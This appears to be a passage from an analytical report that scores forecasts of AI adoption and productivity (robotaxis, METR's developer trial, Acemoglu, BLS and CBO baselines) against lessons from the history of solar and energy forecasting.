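Forecasts were more over-optimistic about how fast driverless taxis would spread than about when they would first appear. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, so a forecast only that driverless taxis would exist somewhere by 2020 would have been right. Expanding took years of mapping cities, satisfying regulators and paying for cars, much as the slow-diffusion camp would expect.

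At least one sceptic missed in the opposite direction. At the start of 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, about eight years before his date. Remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so Brooks can dispute how driverless they are.

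### Developers' estimates of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. They also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to forecast the result.

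| Forecaster | Expected change in time per task with AI | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | −24% | +0.45 |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | +0.40 |
| Machine-learning researchers | −38% | +0.65 |
| Economists | −39% | +0.67 |
| Measured | +19% | |

The errors are positive because the tasks took longer than expected, so every group overestimated how much time AI would save. The two professions, often said to disagree about AI, made nearly the same forecast and nearly the same error. When asked again after finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

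The sample is small, and the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 2 to 39 percent. The participants also knew their code very well, which left less for an assistant to add, and beginners might well have gained.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that returning developers were about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers held back some tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. METR therefore thinks the measured gains are too low and is redesigning the study.

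If 18 percent is roughly right, the developers' forecast of 24 percent was about a year early, a better record than their forecast of early 2025 suggests. But the evidence for that is weak, as METR says.

### Economists and the productivity figures

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate from 2024 is one of the few economic forecasts simple enough to check piece by piece. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably affect within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. This gave a total productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

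AI already looks to be spreading faster than Acemoglu assumed. By spring 2026 it assisted 6.3 percent of American working hours, though hours assisted are not quite the same as tasks profitably changed. Workers in the same survey reported savings worth 2.2 percent of all hours. Labour makes up a little over half of the economy's costs, so if employers turned all of that time into output, the gain would be about 1.2 percent, nearly twice the total he forecast for the decade. But workers may not use the time to produce more, and METR's trial makes it hard to trust people's own estimates of the time they save.

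Official productivity figures can't settle which way the forecasts missed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, towards the bottom of its range over the past two years. Growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. If AI explained the whole difference of 0.6 points, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would be far too low. The difference would be close to the median of 0.68 points a year that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got by putting their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's method. But these estimates are for total factor productivity, while output per hour also rises when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Ordinary swings from year to year are also many times larger than 0.07 points, so the official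 figures could never confirm Acemoglu's estimate, though a long boom could refute it.

Studies that compare industries or places have not settled how AI affects the economy either. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels) finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (Makridis, Highfill and Samuels) finds that output since 2020 has grown faster in the parts of each state's economy where workers report more use of AI. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, so thriving industries may simply have been quicker to adopt AI. The pattern disappears in data by industry alone, and the paper calls its estimates descriptive, not causal.

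Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI, by comparing the reasons firms gave for using it in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products, productivity grew relatively faster. In those where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The data cover whole industries, in which early adopters were a small minority, so they are weak evidence of what any firm achieved.

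Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, argues that productivity gains will show up late in national figures, because tasks that AI cannot do slow down the ones it can. He also thinks the economy may be on the falling part of a productivity J-curve, when companies spend time and money on reorganising and training that the statistics don't count as output. If he is right, weak productivity figures in 2026 are not evidence for the low estimates. But his argument also makes the high estimates harder to refute for several years.

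### Counting the misses

Fourteen of these forecasts have come due and can be scored, with each group's forecast in METR's trial counted once.

| Group | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of companies selling the technology | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers and economists | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Software developers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms forecasting their own use | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The executives' row is weaker evidence of systematic bias than it looks, because three of the five forecasts are about self-driving cars in the same few years, and Altman's counts as a miss only on a strict reading. The executives' forecasts were also included because they became famous, which biases the sample much as it did for energy. Two of the three researchers' forecasts that were too high concern the same 246 programming tasks. The 14 forecasts cover only six separate subjects: code, agents,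 radiology, robotaxis, one trial, and the use of AI by American firms. Researchers collected a whole set of forecasts before anybody knew the result in only two cases, the Census Bureau's survey and METR's trial.

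## Which lessons from energy hold for AI adoption forecasts?

Wall Street analysts are already repeating one error from energy forecasting almost exactly. They keep expecting spending on data centres to level off, as the IEA did with solar panels. The other causes of the energy errors are harder to apply to AI, and a forecaster who overcorrects for them can err in the opposite direction.

### Official baselines that hold technology steady

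The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead. Jobseekers and careers advisers use the figures, and so do state agencies deciding what training to fund. The latest edition, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), covers 2025 to 2035. In its technical note, BLS assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. Like the EIA, BLS says its projections are not a forecast.

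BLS projections resemble the EIA's reference case only in part. The EIA holds the law fixed and estimates how technology will change, but BLS holds fixed the pace of technical change, which is what people dispute about AI. BLS also assumes full employment in the final year, so its projections could not show AI causing mass unemployment even if its staff expected that. If AI made every industry more productive by the same percentage, the method would project higher output and the same number of jobs.

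AI can still move jobs between occupations in the projections, but BLS adjusts for it only where it finds convincing evidence. In the new edition, BLS projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0 percent over the decade, compared with 3.9 percent in the edition published a year earlier. Between the two editions, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to about 21 percent.

The steady figure may prove right. The BLS factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* argues that the bureau's assumption has held up well, partly because employers take time to work new technology into what they do. Slow-diffusion researchers would agree. But an office that waits for convincing evidence will adjust late. If AI does change jobs faster than earlier technologies did, several editions in a row will understate the change, as successive Outlooks understated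 solar power.

BLS now also sorts occupations into four categories by their exposure to AI. Three of the five studies underlying *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rate jobs against AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. BLS warns that "very high" exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Using it as one would also mean starting from old data, as many solar modellers did.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) holds only the law fixed in its economic and budget projections for Congress. CBO (2026) names the spread of generative AI as one reason it expects productivity to grow faster in the coming years. In another publication, CBO explains that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so its figure for AI is a real forecast that people can score against actual outcomes.

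CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the business sector over the next decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Bove's *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (2026) reports that output will be 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a somewhat larger effect, with the boost to productivity growth peaking at 0.2 points in 2032 and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

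| Source | AI's contribution to productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| CBO | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.2 at its peak |
| Aghion and Bunel, by comparison with past technological revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Dynan and colleagues' scenarios | 0.6 to 1.1, including CBO's 0.1 |

The last row gives illustrations rather than forecasts, and like CBO's figure, it covers only the business sector. Still, the highest estimate is almost twenty times the lowest, and a single baseline number doesn't show that spread. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in the whole economy will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026, but it gives no separate range for AI.

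A better baseline would give separate forecasts for slow and fast AI progress, with an uncertainty range for each. Dynan and colleagues do part of this. They estimate that if AI adds another 0.5 points a year, GDP would be about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty, and federal debt after thirty years would be lower by 39 percent of GDP.

About 30 of those 39 points arise because current law and CBO's methods let spending shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow this, since it has kept much of the budget roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. A forecast about AI can therefore be wrong because the budget model it uses assumes that laws won't change. Fortune (2026) describes a similar problem with a Yale Budget Lab scenario, in which AI fully reverses the rise in debt only if the government gives no support to the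 workers AI displaces.

Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider that "exceedingly difficult". A budget planner using them therefore has no probabilities to weigh them by, like a utility choosing among the EIA's 11 cases. Karger and colleagues showed that forecasters can estimate both the probability of a scenario and the growth expected in it. Their median economist gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and expected annual growth of 3.3 percent in that case and 2.5 percent overall. If we treat those medians as averages, growth without rapid progress would be about 2.4 percent. A reader who thinks rapid progress has a 50 percent chance can then calculate a forecast of 2.8 percent without a new survey.

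### Growth that forecasters expect to stop

The flat lines in Wall Street's spending forecasts are the clearest case of projected growth stopping, but an assumed ceiling can have the same effect. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of the economy, and projects that the productivity boost will fade once adoption saturates. If later AI models can do work outside that 40 percent, the ceiling will rise and the boost will probably peak later and higher.

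Forecasters can replace a guess about when growth will stop with a method that they have tested on the past. Farmer and Lafond did this for costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They let y be the logarithm of a technology's unit cost. Each year y changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. To forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the last m years and extends it for τ years. The forecast can go wrong because shocks accumulate, since a bad year raises the cost in every later year as well. It can also go wrong because m years of data give only an estimate of the drift, and any mistake in it repeats every year. Together these give a forecast error with a variance of about

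K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m from the mistaken drift. For solar panels K is 0.15. Ten years ahead, the typical error is 0.82 with five years of data and 0.54 with 33 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, using only data from before each forecast. They made about 6,400 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast cost decline tend to follow one another, so they added a correction. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though they had much less data for those horizons.

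The test has a weakness that matters for AI. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to drop.

The central forecast for solar panels was that their price would fall about 10 percent a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a 5 percent chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The forecasting formula gives a central price of 25 cents for 2025, with a 95 percent range from about 5 cents to $1.27. Panels sold for roughly 10 cents in 2025, or 7 cents in 2013 money. That price was within the range, but the range was so wide that a buyer might have found it of little use.

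AI has too short a history even for that. The full formula also includes a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) to allow for not knowing K exactly, and this factor is infinite with three years of data. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic gives three yearly changes, from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026. Extending their trend for one year worked very well, but three changes are too few to estimate how wrong a forecast for 2030 might be. Quarterly figures would give more points, though neighbouring quarters share most of their shocks.

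### What happened to the 2027 extrapolation

In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the trend in solar output as well as cost. Assuming that output would keep growing by 42.5 percent a year, they projected that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027. They gave no error range and warned that output was more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend. They added that someone who had extended the trend in nuclear output in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

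Solar power fell behind the trend. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports solar generation of 256 TWh in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Generation therefore grew 27 percent a year, which is very fast for an energy source but far below the trend's 42.5 percent. The next table shows the trend alongside the two forecasts for 2025 that Greenpeace compared.

| Solar generation in 2025 | Figure | Signed error |
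|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2014 | 670 TWh | +1.42 |
| Greenpeace, 2015 | 2,551 TWh | +0.09 |
| 42.5 percent growth from 2015 | about 8,800 TWh | −1.16 |
| Outcome | 2,778 TWh | |

The IEA's figure was too low by a factor of four. Extrapolating the trend avoided that bias but gave a figure that was too high by a factor of three, nearly as large an error.

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so solar supplied 8.7 percent of it. Farmer and Lafond put electricity at about 40 percent of primary energy, which makes solar's share of all energy roughly 3.5 percent. That share would have to grow almost sixfold by 2027 to reach 20 percent.

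The same thing could happen with AI. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing 3.8-fold a year from $118 billion, it would reach about $25 trillion at the end of 2030, equal to four-fifths of today's American economy. Nobody expects that, so an extrapolation has to include some chance that growth slows, but it is hard to decide how to include it.

### How growth slows, country by country

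In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted S-curves to each country's wind and solar output and identified the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. In a typical one of these countries, solar output at its fastest rose each year by 0.6 percent of the national electricity supply, and onshore wind output by 0.8 percent. Countries that started later went through the stages of growth more quickly but did not reach higher maximum growth rates.

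In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, solar grows worldwide by more than 1.4 percent of supply a year, which the researchers thought might be hard to achieve. On a logistic curve, the fastest yearly gain is r × K / 4, where r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. If a country's solar share follows this curve, first grows by 40 percent a year and never gains more than 0.6 percentage points in a year, it will level off at 6 percent.

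Solar generation rose by 636 TWh in 2025, or 2.0 percent of the world's electricity. That share is more than three times the typical peak for annual growth in a single country. China supplied more than half of the increase, according to Ember. Growth also restarted in countries where it seemed to be over. Germany installed more than 7 GW of solar a year around 2011, under 2 GW a year in the mid-2010s, and about 15 GW in 2023.

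Growth slowed in one country after another, as an S-curve implies, but a forecaster who extended those slowdowns to the whole world would have forecast too little growth. AI has no close equivalent to national power grids, but adoption may slow separately in each industry and for each type of tool. Chatbot use among office workers could be near its ceiling while the use of coding agents is only starting to grow. Forecasters should fit a separate curve to each and treat each ceiling as a guess with a range around it.

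Forecasts of AI use at work depend heavily on whether growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. The share of American working hours in which AI assists rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half. It will reach about 12 percent in spring 2030 if it keeps gaining the same number of points each year, and about 20 percent if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 10.1 percent in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected 18 percent. Much of the gap between the two groups could come from different assumptions about growth.

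### From users to effects

Advocates of renewables could be right about solar panels and wrong about the energy system, and AI forecasters can likewise be right about the number of users and wrong about productivity. A remedy is to forecast the number of users, how much they use AI, and how much time it saves them, and then multiply the three. In this example, the 2026 figures are survey results from Bick and colleagues, and the 2030 figures are invented only to show how the method works.

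| Quantity | Spring 2026 | 2030 | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for work in a given week | 39.2% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Share of their hours in which they use it | 16% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Time saved per hour of use | 35% | 25% | 2 |
| Share of all working hours saved | 2.2% | 3.6% | 2.3 |

The time saved per hour falls in the example because later users may gain less than early ones and because METR's trial gives reason to doubt workers' reports of their own savings.

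The factor of 2.3 comes from adding the squares of the logarithms, which assumes the errors are independent. The sum 0.22² + 0.41² + 0.69² is about 0.69, its square root is 0.83, and e^0.83 is 2.3. The share of hours saved could then plausibly lie between 1.6 and 8.3 percent. If the errors move together, because a better AI attracts more users who rely on it more and save more time, the range widens to between 1.0 and 13.5 percent.

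Uncertainty about the number of users accounts for only 7 percent of the total variance, while uncertainty about time saved accounts for nearly 70 percent. Knowing exactly how many workers will use AI in 2030 would narrow the factor only from 2.3 to 2.2. Forecasts of user numbers get most of the attention, but in this example they are almost no help in predicting AI's effect on the economy.

We can convert hours saved to output by multiplying by labour's share of costs, about 55 percent. The gain in output rises from 1.2 percent today to 2.0 percent in 2030, or 0.2 points a year. That is twice CBO's figure, even though the example has a modest number of new users and lower savings per hour. The example also assumes that employers turn every saved hour into work, which they may not.

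### Correcting for who made the forecast

In energy, forecasters' incentives did not determine whether their forecasts were too high or too low, and AI companies have also made errors in both directions. Anthropic's revenue forecasts for investors were far too low, while its chief executive's forecast of when AI would write 90 percent of code was too early. Each error fits a motive, but because motives can explain errors in either direction, they are of little use for predicting which way a forecast will be wrong.

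It is safer to adjust a community's forecasts only after measuring its signed errors on questions that other communities have also answered. Different groups have already answered the same questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the survey by Karger and colleagues, so this will be possible as the outcomes become known. Each question needs a fixed definition and data source, because a change like the Census Bureau's rewording could otherwise be mistaken for forecaster bias.

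Even a measured bias calls for less correction than it seems to. Part of any group's average error is luck, and statisticians allow for this by shrinking the average towards zero:

correction = average error × s² / (s² + v/n),

where s is the typical size of the real differences in bias between groups, v is the variance of a single error, and n is the number of separate events behind the errors. Suppose a group's average signed error is −0.6 over five questions, so outcomes came to about 55 percent of what it forecast. If s is 0.3 and single errors typically vary by 0.8, the correction is −0.25. A reader should lower the group's next forecast by 22 percent, rather than 45. If the five questions really concern two events, as several famous forecasts about self-driving cars concern the same few years of one industry, the reader should lower it by only 12 percent.

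A biased forecast still contains information, so it is unsafe to take an interested party's forecast as evidence for the opposite, as some readers do. A reader who assumed the opposite of Dario Amodei's forecast would have expected AI to write little code by the end of 2026, but it wrote over 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and about 75 percent at Google.

Correcting a forecast for past bias can make it less accurate when conditions change. Solar analysts had underestimated annual additions for almost two decades when BNEF forecast 649 GW for 2026. If its latest figure of 556 GW holds, that forecast was 17 percent too high, and raising it by a tenth to correct for past underestimates would have made it 28 percent too high.

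Correcting for past bias would have worked in some cases. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The same industry kept forecasting the same quantity and kept erring in the same direction. Nobody has a record like that for AI. Even with decades of editions to learn from, Kaack and colleagues found that correcting the EIA's projections for past bias made most of them worse.

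### Where AI differs from energy

AI user numbers are a poor match for solar capacity because software can reach new users without the extra manufacturing that more solar power requires. ChatGPT gained about 1.2 billion weekly users in four years. Forecasts of user numbers based on how fast physical equipment spreads are therefore likely to be too low.

Heavy use of AI is different because it needs chips, buildings and power. Data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, according to Energy Institute figures in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. That is about 2.5 percent of the world's electricity and nearly as much as total demand grew that year. The IEA's figure for 2024 was 415 TWh. Use is very unlikely to have almost doubled in a year, so the two organisations must be counting different things. A power shortage would probably limit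 agents that run for hours before it limited people asking a chatbot a question, so it would affect the amount of use more than the number of users.

AI also becomes a different product as it spreads, whereas a solar panel does the same thing it did in 1976 at a lower price. In 2023, someone who typed a question counted as an AI user, and by 2026 a user might hand over a whole programming task. A curve fitted to "AI use" across those years combines different products, and its ceiling depends on abilities that did not exist when the curve began.

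AI may speed up its own development. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. If each generation of models makes the next arrive sooner, forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress will be too low. BLS acknowledges that AI could push progress above its historical rate but has no data to estimate by how much. Solar power also had a feedback loop, between sales and costs, but its growth rate still fell as it got bigger. And faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily lead to faster adoption.

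The record for AI is also very short. Researchers could check thirty years of IEA Outlooks, but only 14 AI forecasts about work, on six subjects, have come due. Most were made in the first few years of a new product, and solar forecasts from that early stage were also the least informative about what came later.

### How each camp could answer

Researchers who expect fast diffusion can object that the energy record is mostly about replacing equipment. A country cannot close its coal plants until it has built something else, and Greenpeace's worst errors came from boilers, lorries and factories that owners had no reason to scrap. AI runs on phones and computers that people already own. Training staff, rewriting software and redesigning office work slow its adoption, but a capable AI could do much of that work itself. Electricity could not rewire a factory, so if AI can do the equivalent, the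 slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide. In that case, baselines that assume a historical pace will fail in the same way as the IEA's.

Researchers who expect slow diffusion, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, can reply that solar power was easier to adopt than AI. Electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from coal, yet solar still supplies only a few percent of the world's energy after decades of rapid growth. A diagnosis or contract written by AI is not interchangeable with a professional's, because someone has to check it and take responsibility for it, and a better model does not remove the liability. On this view, AI's effects should lag behind its user numbers by even more than solar's share of energy lagged behind its sales.

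If the fast view is right, people who already use AI should hand over whole tasks to it, and the share of their hours in which they use it should rise steeply from 16 percent, whereas if the slow view is right, that share should rise slowly and most of the growth in assisted hours should come from new users. New users accounted for about three-quarters of that growth up to spring 2026. This favours the slow view so far, although good coding agents had been available for only a few months by then.
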